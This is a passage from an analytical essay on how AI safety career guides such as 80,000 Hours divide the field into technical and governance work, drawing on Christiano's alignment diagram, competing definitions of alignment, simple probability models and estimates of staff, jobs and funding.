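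The guides also share too much material to count as independent opinions. When AISafety.com launched in May 2024, its jobs came from the 80,000 Hours job board and its introductory video was adapted from an 80,000 Hours video, according to the credits in the launch post, *AISafety.com*. Its reading guide came from AISafety.info. BlueDot closed its own job board and, in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Working on AI Safety*, recommended the 80,000 Hours board because it listed a wider range of opportunities. Most of the listings on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good.

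A website can list vacancies from another job board without using that board's categories. AISafety.com started with jobs from 80,000 Hours, but by 2026 visitors could sort its listings by skill. A shared source still limits what a newcomer can find. If the staff of 80,000 Hours decided that a certain kind of job didn't help with AI risk, those jobs could disappear from several websites at once, and a reader who checked three of them might think that three organisations had reached the same conclusion.

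Explanatory guides also referred readers to one another. Rogers-Smith told readers who didn't yet know the arguments for alignment to start with introductions by Ngo, Karnofsky and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky couldn't give individual help with the careers in his table, so he suggested 80,000 Hours as a starting point. Advisers also share such pages in conversation. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources*, which announced a redesign of AISafety.com, someone familiar with AI Safety Quest wrote that its advisers shared the site more than any other resource and could structure about a third of their calls as a tour of it.

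80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) recommends Emerging Tech Policy Careers for its more than 100 guides to working in US AI policy. In September 2025, BlueDot added a note to its own page on US policy careers calling Horizon's website a better alternative. Someone who chooses governance at 80,000 Hours or BlueDot may therefore get most of their practical advice from a guide to Congress, think tanks and federal agencies that has no category for alignment.

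## Whether a division of jobs is also a division of the problem

Career guides list technical research and governance as kinds of work that people can do about AI risk, but a division of jobs is not necessarily a division of the problem. Surgeons, nurses and cleaners do different jobs in a hospital, for example, yet all of them have to deal with infection. A reader of the guides could easily conclude that the risk itself has a technical part, which includes alignment, and a political part. One way to test this is to compare the guides with a description of the problem written for a different purpose.

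### Christiano's diagram and the guides

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose career Wiblin had used as an example in 2017, drew such a description as a diagram for a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2019. In the accompanying post, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), he wrote that he often wished "people were clearer about some of these distinctions". The diagram is a tree with the goal of making AI go well at the top and three branches below it: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects.

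Christiano counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An aligned system could still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect, and preventing such mistakes is a matter of competence. In his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (published 2020), he suggested that competence might improve with time, but that alignment would probably remain a challenge even as AI became more sophisticated.

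The alignment branch divides again, according to what people do about the "alignment tax", which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, compared with unaligned AI. Suppose a company has to spend a fifth more to train a model that really tries to do what people want. Researchers could reduce the tax by finding a cheaper method. Other people could get companies to pay it, either by persuading them one at a time or by arranging for all of them to pay, perhaps through a law or treaty, so that none falls behind. In Christiano's tree, reducing the tax and getting companies to pay it are both part of making AI aligned.

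Only the levels below it are purely technical. To reduce the tax, researchers can develop algorithms that are easier to align or look for ways to align existing ones. With systems that learn, they have to choose a training objective that rewards what people want ("outer alignment") and make sure the system keeps pursuing it in unfamiliar situations ("inner alignment"). Choosing the objective becomes harder when a system can do things no human teacher can judge. One idea is to build a better teacher, such as a group of people with AI assistants. Christiano highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time, and they covered only part of the tree.

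The branches do not correspond to the guides' categories:

| Part of the tree | Who would do the work |
|---|---|
| Making AI competent | Ordinary AI researchers and engineers, mostly at companies |
| Paying the alignment tax | Governance staff, advocates, and people who write companies' safety rules |
| Reducing the alignment tax | Technical safety researchers |
| Coping with the effects of AI | Officials, lawyers, economists, security engineers, and specialists in pandemics or war |

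Governance appears twice, once inside alignment and once outside it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the diagram for an alignment research newsletter, noted this in a comment on Christiano's post and added that better coordination often helps with both. His example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers concerned about its publication had developed detectors for machine-written text and coordinated on when not to release a model. Shah put the detectors under paying the tax and the coordination under coping with effects. The reverse seems at least as natural, since a detector helps people live with models that already exist, while a developer who holds a model back gives something up for the sake of safety.

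Technical safety work also spans more than one part of the problem. Christiano excludes secure environments from alignment, but 80,000 Hours lists them as technical safety work. An engineer who builds one is therefore working on safety but not on alignment in Christiano's sense, while a lawyer who drafts a rule making companies pay the alignment tax is working on alignment.

The guides have no category for making AI competent, although Christiano's goal requires it. Most AI researchers already do this work, and a more capable system is also more dangerous if its aims are bad. Someone who only wanted to prevent human extinction might leave competence out, but someone who wanted AI to cure diseases could not. So the parts of the problem depend on the goal, even before anyone considers jobs.

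One reader later extended the tree by placing alignment inside a larger category, delegation, which the researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger had proposed. Delegation covers every case in which people hand tasks to AI systems, and alignment in Christiano's sense is the simplest case, with one person and one system. When there are many of each, serving every user faithfully may not be enough to prevent harm. For example, ten fishing companies could each have an AI manager that does exactly what its owner wants, and together the managers could catch all the fish in the sea.

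It is hard to assign this part of the problem to one kind of job. Governments set fishing quotas, but 80,000 Hours also lists "cooperative AI", the design of incentives and protocols that lead AI systems to cooperate with one another, as technical safety work. The extended tree has another branch for "deconfusion", or making concepts such as alignment clear enough to reason about. A mathematician, a philosopher or someone on the path that 80,000 Hours calls macrostrategy could do that work.

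### Tasks with more than one category

The guides themselves often put the same task in two places. These examples all come from 80,000 Hours:

| Task | As technical work | As governance or policy work |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Protecting a model from theft or escape | Writing security standards |
| Evaluation | Testing what a model can do and tends to do | Setting testing protocols and auditing companies |
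| Shutdown | Building a switch that the model cannot alter | Planning coordinated efforts to stop software that is already running |
| Containment | Building a sandbox | Getting companies to use one |
| Choosing an AI system's goals | Training a model on a written set of rules | Deciding which goals a powerful system should have |

80,000 Hours' current profile on loss of control lists information security among the technical approaches, as a way to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keep dangerous systems from getting out. Further down, the same page lists security as a separate job. The 2024 80,000 Hours update on AI careers listed information security standards among the new approaches in governance. All three classifications make sense, because the engineer who encrypts a model's files and the official who requires encryption have different jobs with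 the same purpose.

Some jobs cannot be divided even in this way. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* advertised for a "standards researcher" at an organisation called Security Level 5. The researcher would study open questions about security controls and draft standards for AI infrastructure that must withstand attacks by nation states. The board tagged the job with both "Information security" and "AI safety & policy". The researcher would need to know how attackers break into a data centre, but would spend much of the day working out the exact wording of a document.

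Evaluation also falls under both technical safety and governance, as do some of the organisations that do it. 80,000 Hours refers readers to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute for details of evaluation as a technical method. In its review of technical governance, it presents METR as a leader among third-party auditors and recommends Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, as another possible employer. In its review of policy research, it includes methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities among the things a policy researcher might work on. METR's staff have the same jobs whether their work is described as technical safety or governance. A test developed as research can become part of governance when a company has to pass it.

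80,000 Hours says that an off-switch might come from technical research or from careful governance, and that sandboxing would need "targeted efforts in both technical safety and governance". It says this in its answers to objections, so a reader who skipped to the career advice would miss it.

Wiblin put the choice of a machine's goals under strategy in 2017, so a reader of his profile would have taken alignment to mean getting a machine to follow its goals properly once somebody else had chosen them. The current profile includes "constitutional AI" among the technical methods. Developers give a model a written constitution of rules, have it revise answers that break them, and train it on the revised answers. Whoever writes those rules partly chooses the model's goals. 80,000 Hours describes the method in one sentence, without mentioning who should write the rules.

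The word "alignment" gives little help in sorting this out. In a footnote to the profile, 80,000 Hours lists six definitions and explains that it has largely avoided the term because people disagree so much about it. Four of the definitions, from Christiano, Critch, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and Evan Hubinger, are enough to show how much depends on the choice:

| An AI system is aligned if it... | A loyal system that makes terrible mistakes | A system that skilfully helps its operator plan a coup |
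|---|---|---|
| is trying to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | Aligned | Aligned |
| is succeeding in doing what a person or institution wants (Critch) | Not aligned | Aligned with the operator |
| acts in the interests of humans (Soares and Fallenstein) | Probably not aligned | Not aligned |
| takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous (Hubinger) | Not aligned | Not aligned |

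The last two definitions again raise the question of who decides what is good, and computer scientists have no special authority on that. A newcomer who treated "alignment" as another name for the technical column would count sandboxes as alignment, though Christiano does not. They would also leave out laws that make companies pay the alignment tax, which are part of his tree.

People who work on the subject also take these categories to imply priorities. When Christiano proposed his narrow definition in 2018, Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, objected that it moved some urgent problems into "competence" and so implied that they mattered less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by AI. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities, and said he should not have defended his definition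 by saying that other problems were less urgent. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment should take priority, and wanted a separate word for it so that people could compare it with other problems.

### Why the job ranked first may not be the most important

Readers can make a similar mistake with a ranking of jobs. 80,000 Hours moved governance above technical research in 2024, largely because of the opportunities in governance. This does not imply that alignment research had become less important, as a small invented example shows.

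Suppose that making AI go well takes both a technical solution and enough governance to get companies to use it. The technical part has a 50% chance of success, the governance part has a 20% chance, and neither affects the other. The chance that both succeed is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Now suppose that a group of newcomers can raise either chance by one percentage point. If they join the technical side, the chance of overall success becomes 0.51 × 0.2 = 0.102, a gain of 0.002. If they join the governance side, it becomes 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, a gain of 0.005. The newcomers do two and a half times as much good in governance, so a guide that ranks jobs by marginal value should put governance first. Yet the technical part is just as necessary as before, because if its chance fell to zero, the chance of overall success would be zero too.

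If the chance of overall success is the chance that technical safety succeeds multiplied by the chance that governance succeeds, an equal improvement is worth more in the part less likely to succeed, because it is multiplied by the other part's higher chance. A high rank for governance could therefore mean that governance is going badly, and is weak evidence of how much of the problem governance would solve.

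The example assumes that the same effort produces the same improvement on both sides. If the newcomers were excellent mathematicians who could raise the technical chance by three points, they would add 0.006 there and 0.005 in governance. Technical work would be the better choice for them whenever they could raise that chance by more than two and a half points. In a crowded field, the same effort might produce a smaller improvement, since the easiest improvements would already have been made.

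The two parts are unlikely to be independent either. A method that makes alignment cheap also makes it easier to pass a law requiring alignment, because companies have less reason to resist. Suppose governance succeeds 30% of the time when the technical work succeeds and 10% of the time when it fails. Governance's overall chance of success is still 20%, but the chance that both succeed rises to 0.15. Raising the chance of technical success by one percentage point now adds 0.003 to the chance that both succeed.

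It may not even be true that both parts are needed. A treaty that stopped everyone from building dangerous systems could prevent a catastrophe without any technical solution, at least while it lasted. A safe method that was also the cheapest might spread without any law. If either part were enough by itself, the same starting chances would produce the opposite ranking:

| How the parts fit together | Chance of success | Gain from one more technical point | Gain from one more governance point |
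|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, independent | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Both needed, technical success helps governance | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Either one is enough, independent | 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

A reader can't tell from a list of jobs, or from its order, which row is closest to the truth. To infer the structure of the problem from a ranking, the reader would need to know the chances, the effect of extra effort, and how the two kinds of work affect each other. The guides publish rough guesses about some of these for AI risk as a whole, but not for the two parts separately.

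The order in which jobs need to be done can also affect how people rank them. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as wanting all AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. For someone who holds that view, stopping development is the urgent job because alignment is so important.

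Großmann objects that the institute treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all. The invented example has the same fault, because it gives the technical part a single chance of success, as if researchers would either have the solution or not. Großmann argues that people would have to keep adapting their methods as systems, users and institutions changed, and that even rare failures could add up at a large scale. A system that fails once in a million decisions would fail about once a day on average if it made a million decisions a day. If Großmann is right, the technical people would never finish and hand over to the governance people.

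### Whether the split misleads

Some writers, including Travis LaCroix of Durham University in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), think the division into technical and governance work rests on a mistaken view of alignment. LaCroix starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, who may want something different or know things the principal doesn't. Employers have this problem with employees, and citizens with the politicians they elect.

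LaCroix argues that an AI system can be misaligned in three ways. Its formal objective may not capture what people want, people may be unable to see or check what it is doing, or the people it affects may want different things from it. His example is software that predicts crime from past arrests. If the police were biased in whom they arrested, the data are a poor guide to crime. The bias is also hard to see, and the neighbourhoods that suffer most from the errors have the least power to correct them.

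No single job category covers this case. A data scientist could look for better data and an auditor could expose the errors, but a city council might still have to decide whether the police should use the software at all. LaCroix concludes that alignment is primarily a social and political problem, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there. He expects conflicts of this kind to grow as AI systems become more general and affect more people. If he is right, a guide that lists alignment under technical research misclassifies it.

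The philosopher Iason Gabriel had already argued for a more modest version. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he distinguished systems that follow instructions from those that follow people's intentions, preferences, interests or values, and argued that the technical and moral sides of the problem affect each other. According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), he questioned the "simple thesis" that people can work on the technical challenge separately from the moral one. Different targets need different data, for instance, and its cost and reliability affect which methods are feasible. A company can ask users whether a model followed their instructions, but finding out whether it served the values of a whole society is much harder and might take a different method.

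Some evidence also suggests that researchers have neglected the moral side. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of published research, found that the research focused on technical questions and warned that this could leave out important parts of the alignment process, such as deciding which principles a system should follow. The review covers research, so it doesn't show that career guides caused the imbalance.

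Großmann takes the objection furthest. He argues that human values do not provide one fixed target, partly because AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. He also argues that individually aligned systems can be harmful as a group, and cites a study in which organisations of several AI agents became better at reaching their goals but less aligned. He wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional work rather than replace it.

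The obvious defence of the guides is that people need simple categories to specialise. A student has to choose a degree, and an employer has to write a job description, without waiting for agreement on what alignment is. Telling someone that they would make a good technical researcher does not imply that technical research is sufficient, just as a medical school's course in surgery does not imply that surgery cures everything.

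Shah gave a version of this defence in his comments on the extended tree. He accepted that aligning one system with one person would not guarantee that AI went well. But he argued that this was an unusually clear technical problem, which researchers could work on in advance without predicting what governments would do. A solution would also help with the harder cases, because people who wanted a fair outcome for many users would benefit from a system that aimed at fairness. He thought that existing institutions such as courts, police and competition authorities could handle most of the rest better than technical researchers could. He did technical work because he was much better at it, and he supported the people who worked on governance.

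This answers much of the objection. Even if LaCroix is right that alignment is a political problem, it does not follow that the same people should write the software and settle whose interests count. He says that his three sources of misalignment can be separated in analysis, though they interact in practice, and that his approach complements technical methods rather than replacing them. He and Großmann both want technical work to continue. Much of the disagreement is about whether "alignment" should refer to one contribution or to the whole result.

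LaCroix's argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Police and residents may want very different things from crime-prediction software. But if an AI system tried to take power from everyone, both groups and the company that built it would presumably want it to fail. People would still disagree about who should bear the cost of preventing this, or how long to delay a useful product, but they would need much less agreement about values to know that something had gone wrong.

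Part of Großmann's argument even supports a narrow use of the word "alignment". He points out that a bad outcome does not prove that a system was misaligned. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. If Transformers did serious harm decades later, anyone who judged by results would have to call the original system misaligned, even though it had done what people wanted at the time. If "alignment" covers everything that could go wrong, calling a failure misalignment does not help anyone find its cause. This counts against guides that use "alignment" for the whole field at least as much as against those that file it under technical research.

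The defence is weaker where a task falls between the categories. Researchers who assume that somebody else will choose the target may develop a method that works for only one kind of target, and policy staff may assume that a model's rules are a technical detail. To write a constitution for a model, someone has to understand how training uses the rules and have a view about what they should be. None of the eight AI paths that 80,000 Hours listed in June 2026 was named after this work, so a newcomer would have had trouble finding it from the list, even if people were already doing it.

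Simple categories might also contribute to the shortage of people in technical governance. According to 80,000 Hours, policy organisations have far more openings for people with technical skills than qualified people to fill them. One would expect this if people good at mathematics had learned that they belonged in technical research. But the same review says that these jobs are often less secure than technical jobs in industry, and that insecurity, combined with the lower pay, could be enough to cause a shortage.

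80,000 Hours already corrects for the problem to some extent. That review describes a "technical-policy spectrum" and advises readers to try very technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry before deciding where they fit. It also reports that several experts considered bridging the two sides one of the most useful skills. Specialists can keep their simple job titles if they know what neighbouring specialists depend on them for, but they can't learn this from the titles, so a guide has to explain it. For example, it could explain to a lawyer that making companies pay for safer training is a way of working on alignment.

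## Where the people, jobs and money went

Most people who joined the field went into technical research, as one would expect if the guides taught newcomers that alignment was the main task. The main estimates since 2017 that separate technical work from governance all show a technical majority, although it had shrunk to about 55% by 2025. These estimates are rough and depend heavily on whom the estimators counted.

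### Fewer than 100 people in 2017

In his 2017 profile, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and that spending on the problem would come to $9 million that year. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours had put the funding at "well under $10 million a year". Wiblin did not divide his figures between technical and strategy work, but his spending totals match those of Seb Farquhar, who did. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Farquhar, covers organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These are his estimates in millions of dollars:

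| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Strategy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Technical share | 54% | 72% | 71% | 62% |

The 2017 total leaves out rationality training, for which Farquhar had no figures yet. He also gave a total of $10.5 million that included a guess for rationality training. Using that total would lower the technical share to 54%.

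Technical work probably had a smaller share of the people than of the money, because AI companies paid so much more than nonprofits. Farquhar assumed each safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $2.1 million he forecast for companies in 2017 would pay for about seven people. A researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much work.

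Farquhar also left out two large groups: computer scientists whose ordinary work might turn out to help with safety, and people working on near-term AI policy. Including the computer scientists could have made the technical share much larger, while including the policy workers could have made it much smaller.

### Two estimates for 2022

Hilton estimated in August 2022 that about 300 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, about 200 of them in technical safety research. His 90% confidence interval for the total ran from about 100 to 1,500. He did not count people still training for such work, or the staff of 80,000 Hours, including himself. He was unsure whether to count the operations teams of AI safety organisations, but thought such questions mattered much less than the errors in the data.

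In December he raised the total to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000, and the technical share by about eight percentage points, to about three-quarters. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2022), he explains that he had spent three or four hours on the old figure and about two days on the new one. He thought the estimate had improved, not that the field had grown noticeably, so little of the rise in the technical share came from people changing jobs.

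Hilton used three methods to reach the new figure, all meant to follow the same rules about whom to include. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Method | Technical | Governance and strategy | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lists in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 | 56% |
| Gavin Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 | 100 | 85% |
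| Stephen McAleese's estimate, adapted | 267 | 81 | 77% |

He combined the three estimates in each column using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which gives about 312 technical workers and 107 others. The method based on Leech's figures gave by far the highest estimate of technical workers, and it included a guess about how much academic computer science was relevant. So much of the technical majority in 2022 depended on how many university researchers one counted as working on AI safety outside AI safety organisations.

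One reader disliked the whole idea of counting people who work "directly" on existential risk. They said it discounted many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people Hilton counted, and could make those researchers feel unwelcome.

Counting support staff makes an even larger difference. Hilton guessed that another 800 people worked in complementary roles. Including them reduces the 300 or so technical researchers to a quarter of the field. But his 90% interval for support staff ran from 2 to 2,357, so that share could be far off. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that even at a research organisation, around half of the staff did work other than research. At that ratio, the field would have had about 400 support staff in 2022, and technical researchers would have made up 38% of the total.

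### From 1,100 people to "a few thousand"

Three years later, McAleese published a new count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents and 49 non-technical ones with 500, so technical organisations have 55% of the full-time equivalents. The non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy. For each organisation, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess".

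At AI companies, McAleese tried to count only teams that worked full time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally. One reader was surprised by his low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 he had listed. McAleese agreed that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

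80,000 Hours uses his total of 1,100 in its current profile on loss of control but suspects it is too low, because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That description is a little too strict, since the list includes Google DeepMind. But its suspicion is still reasonable, especially for universities, where someone can work on safety for years without belonging to a safety organisation.

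The technical share is again sensitive to a few decisions. In an early version of his list, McAleese put 50 people who evaluated models at the UK's AI Security Institute under technical work and 25 of the institute's staff under governance. Moving those 50 people to governance would make the field almost exactly half technical. If AI companies employed 300 more technical safety staff than he counted, the technical share would rise to 64%. Including the security staff of the large AI companies could also raise it considerably, since only about 20 people on the early list worked at organisations he classified under AI security.

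In February 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. Its current profile on loss of control gives a similar rough estimate for people working on "major AI risks", and notes that not all of them work on power-seeking AI. The profile doesn't explain how the total was calculated or divide it by kind of work. The increase from 1,100 is mostly due to a broader definition, and possibly also to some growth.

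| Date | Size of the field | Technical share | Effect of a different definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 people; $9.1 million | 62% of the money | 54% with rationality training |
| August 2022 | 300 people | About 67% | Not clear |
| December 2022 | 400 people | About 75% | About 25% with Hilton's guess for support staff |
| 2025 | 1,104 people | 55% | 50% with the AI Security Institute's evaluators under governance |
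| 2026 | "A few thousand" people | No estimate | Not clear |

### What employers were looking for

Vacancies show whom employers wanted to hire, which can differ from who already works in a field. The 80,000 Hours job board carried an average of 63 new AI-related vacancies a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to the organization's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Weronika Zurek later obtained the board's records from March 2023 to March 2026 for *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). If both used the same definition of an AI job, the board must have averaged about 125 new AI vacancies a month after the start of 2025.

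80,000 Hours labels each vacancy with one or more skills, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Employer | Vacancies | Research | Policy | Another common skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 3,654 | 43% | 24% | Software engineering, 21% |
| Large AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% | Information security, 49% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 47% | 30% | Outreach, 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% | Software engineering, 24% |
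| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% | Information security, 20% |

More than half of the vacancies, including many at small companies, fall outside Zurek's four groups of employers. The AI Security Institute accounts for 215 of the 386 vacancies at public institutions.

None of the labels means "technical safety" or "governance", and "research" can refer to either. Nearly half of the policy vacancies also had the research label. Counting every policy vacancy as governance, and every research vacancy without a policy label as technical, would give 890 governance jobs and 1,157 technical ones, or 57% technical. Adding software jobs without the research label would raise the technical share to about 64%. Both figures leave out much of the work in operations (19% of all vacancies) and management (14%), which could support either side.

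Leadership jobs look very different. Of 349 leadership vacancies, 34% asked for policy skills and only 9% for research skills. A director of research may mainly need to be good at managing people, so the gap doesn't mean that employers considered policy more important. Zurek also points out that many leadership jobs probably require technical knowledge that the labels don't show.

These figures partly reflect the judgement of the people who run the board. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs it thinks could help with a career in reducing the largest risks from AI. It says it is "surely mistaken" about some of them, and that it may know more about nonprofits than about other employers.

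The 80,000 Hours job board can quickly change which jobs it lists. In *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager expected little effect on the audience, since about 88% of users over roughly the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. The decision didn't favour technical work over governance, but a similar decision about which AI jobs to list could change the balance between the two without any employer changing its plans.

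By August 2026, it was difficult to compare technical safety and governance jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board because both were in a single category, "AI safety & policy". OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had 28 open jobs in safety, policy and security, with no separate totals.

### Money since 2020

Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, over five times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. Spending has grown a great deal since. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, was planning to give $100 million in 2026.

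Coefficient Giving is the largest funder and the hardest to analyse. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from the previous year, but this covers every cause it supports, including global health. The bulletin's author did not know how much Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety through unpublished grants. An estimate of the split between technical and governance funding based only on public grants could therefore be badly wrong, particularly if the funder has more reason to keep political grants private.

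A single governance grant can be large by the field's old standards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered grants that typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year. One grant at the top of that range would have paid for nearly all the strategy work Farquhar expected in 2017. The call covered technical governance, law and international coordination, so even a complete list of governance grants would include a good deal of technical work.

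### What could explain a technical majority

The guides could have produced a technical majority by teaching that alignment was the main task, but that majority could also have had several other causes.

The technical share of spending on AI risk jumped in 2015 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grew and AI companies began to take part. Grants from the Future of Life Institute paid for more small technical projects in 2016. Farquhar thought that non-technical work lagged because it was harder to say how someone should enter it. He also noted that organisations were holding back on outreach for fear of presenting the issue badly. A student in 2017 might have believed that governance mattered just as much and still have chosen technical research because it had a clear way in and funding.

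*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. AI companies produced the equivalent of 255 papers on safety and reliability, mostly on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and consistently gave policy and governance a low priority. Paper counts probably understate the companies' interest in governance, because people who write a company's safety rules or talk to governments seldom need to publish. In Zurek's data, one in seven vacancies at the large AI companies asked for policy skills, but many more of the openings were technical.

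The field also recruited from a small group of people. Hilton wrote in 2022 that the founders of any AI safety organisation were likely to come from effective altruism. If the movement's student groups happened to attract many mathematicians and programmers, most recruits would do technical work regardless of the advice in the guides. But recruitment from effective altruism also makes it more plausible that the guides influenced people's choices, since so many people in the movement had read 80,000 Hours.

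With this many explanations, a technical majority should hardly change anyone's mind about the guides. Suppose someone begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that the guides taught alignment as the main task. If they did, a technical majority might be 90% likely. If they didn't, the funding, the employers and the recruits' own tastes might still make it 80% likely. After learning that there was a technical majority, this person should believe with a probability of

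0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

that the guides taught it, up from 0.50. The exact inputs are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the majority would have been likely anyway.

Even if most of the field is technical, most of it may not work on alignment. On the early version of McAleese's 2025 list, about 100 of the technical staff worked at METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, which mainly test models. Without them, technical staff would make up about 46% of the field. Some evaluators look for misalignment, so they may belong under alignment. But others on the technical list worked on security or on controlling systems that might be unsafe, which isn't alignment in Christiano's narrow sense.

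### Whether the share changed after August 2024

The technical share fell between 2022 and 2025. McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, and about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers in 2025. The change is consistent with people following 80,000 Hours, which ranked governance above technical research in August 2024.

Some of that increase came from adding organizations to the list. In 2025 he included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which together had 48 people on the early version. All three existed in 2022 but weren't on his list then.

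McAleese's estimates for the years in between can't show when the change happened, because he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. His method gives more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas Wiblin thought there were fewer than 100 people in total, technical or not, in 2017. McAleese also found that non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, but given his assumption, this means only that more non-technical organisations opened around then.

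80,000 Hours found that demand for policy skills on its job board began to rise after mid-2023, about a year before the new ranking, and stayed high in 2024. It also gave the growing number of governance vacancies as one reason for changing the ranking. At least part of the influence must therefore have run from the jobs to the guide.

Governments were also hiring for their own reasons. Of the 489 non-technical staff on McAleese's early list, 107 worked at organisations that opened in 2024 or 2025, and 50 of those were at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The office would have needed staff even if 80,000 Hours had left technical research at the top.

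A late 2024 count using the same list as the 2025 count would give a better idea of the timing, but it wouldn't establish the cause. Many readers who changed their plans in August 2024 would have needed a year or more to find a governance job, and by then they would also have seen new laws, new funding and much more news about AI. To measure the ranking's effect, someone would have to compare what its readers did next with what similar people who hadn't read it did.

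## What newcomers and guide writers say was learned

Asking readers would be the most direct way to find out what they learned from the guides. The published results of the main reader surveys show how many thought AI was a pressing problem, how many changed their plans and how many credited 80,000 Hours, but not whether they saw alignment as the main task or as one kind of work alongside governance. Interviews and personal accounts come closer to answering that question, but they are few, and most come from people who work in the field or have strong opinions about it.

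### Surveys of readers

An early survey used a format that could have answered the question, but it came two years before 80,000 Hours published its first profile of AI risk. 80,000 Hours (2014) asked people whether engaging with the organisation had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and told them to be "brutally honest". Of those who answered, 66 (32%) said yes and 139 (68%) said no. Most also wrote a few sentences about what they had intended to do before and afterwards, which staff used to judge which changes were significant. Answers like these could show, for example, a student giving up law for computer science because of a page about AI.

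In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked people which problems they currently thought were most pressing and let them choose as many as they liked. The summary of the results gives a single figure of 59% for "AI safety and AI policy", compared with 57% for existential risk, 49% for climate change, and 47% for poverty and health. The 59% would include both respondents who thought only alignment research mattered and those who thought only laws mattered.

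The respondents were also more committed than most visitors to the website. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and on social media, and emailed everyone it had advised and some people it had turned down. Senior staff also wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. About 61% of respondents already knew of effective altruism when they found 80,000 Hours, and 72% said they were at least moderately engaged with the movement. Someone who read the 2017 profile, decided they weren't good enough at mathematics and never came back would have been among the least likely to answer.

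About half of the 2,138 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their social impact, and 26 said it had reduced their impact. The themes in the negative answers were demoralisation and unsuitable career choices. Either could equally describe someone who believed that only technical research counted and then failed at it, or someone who took a government job and hated it.

80,000 Hours also records "plan changes", major career decisions that people say they might not have made without it. By the end of 2022, it had recorded 604 and guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000. In a discussion of its review of 2021 and 2022, Brenton Mayer, who had been responsible for evaluating its impact, listed the weaknesses of its main measure of these changes. The results arrive years late. They depend on judgement calls, and two people scoring the same case often disagree. Most of the cases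 also come from interviews by the organisation's own staff, whom people may want to please.

Those interviews could still be the best evidence of which pages changed which readers' minds, because the interviewers can ask why someone chose one job over another. Mayer said 80,000 Hours can't share the case studies publicly.

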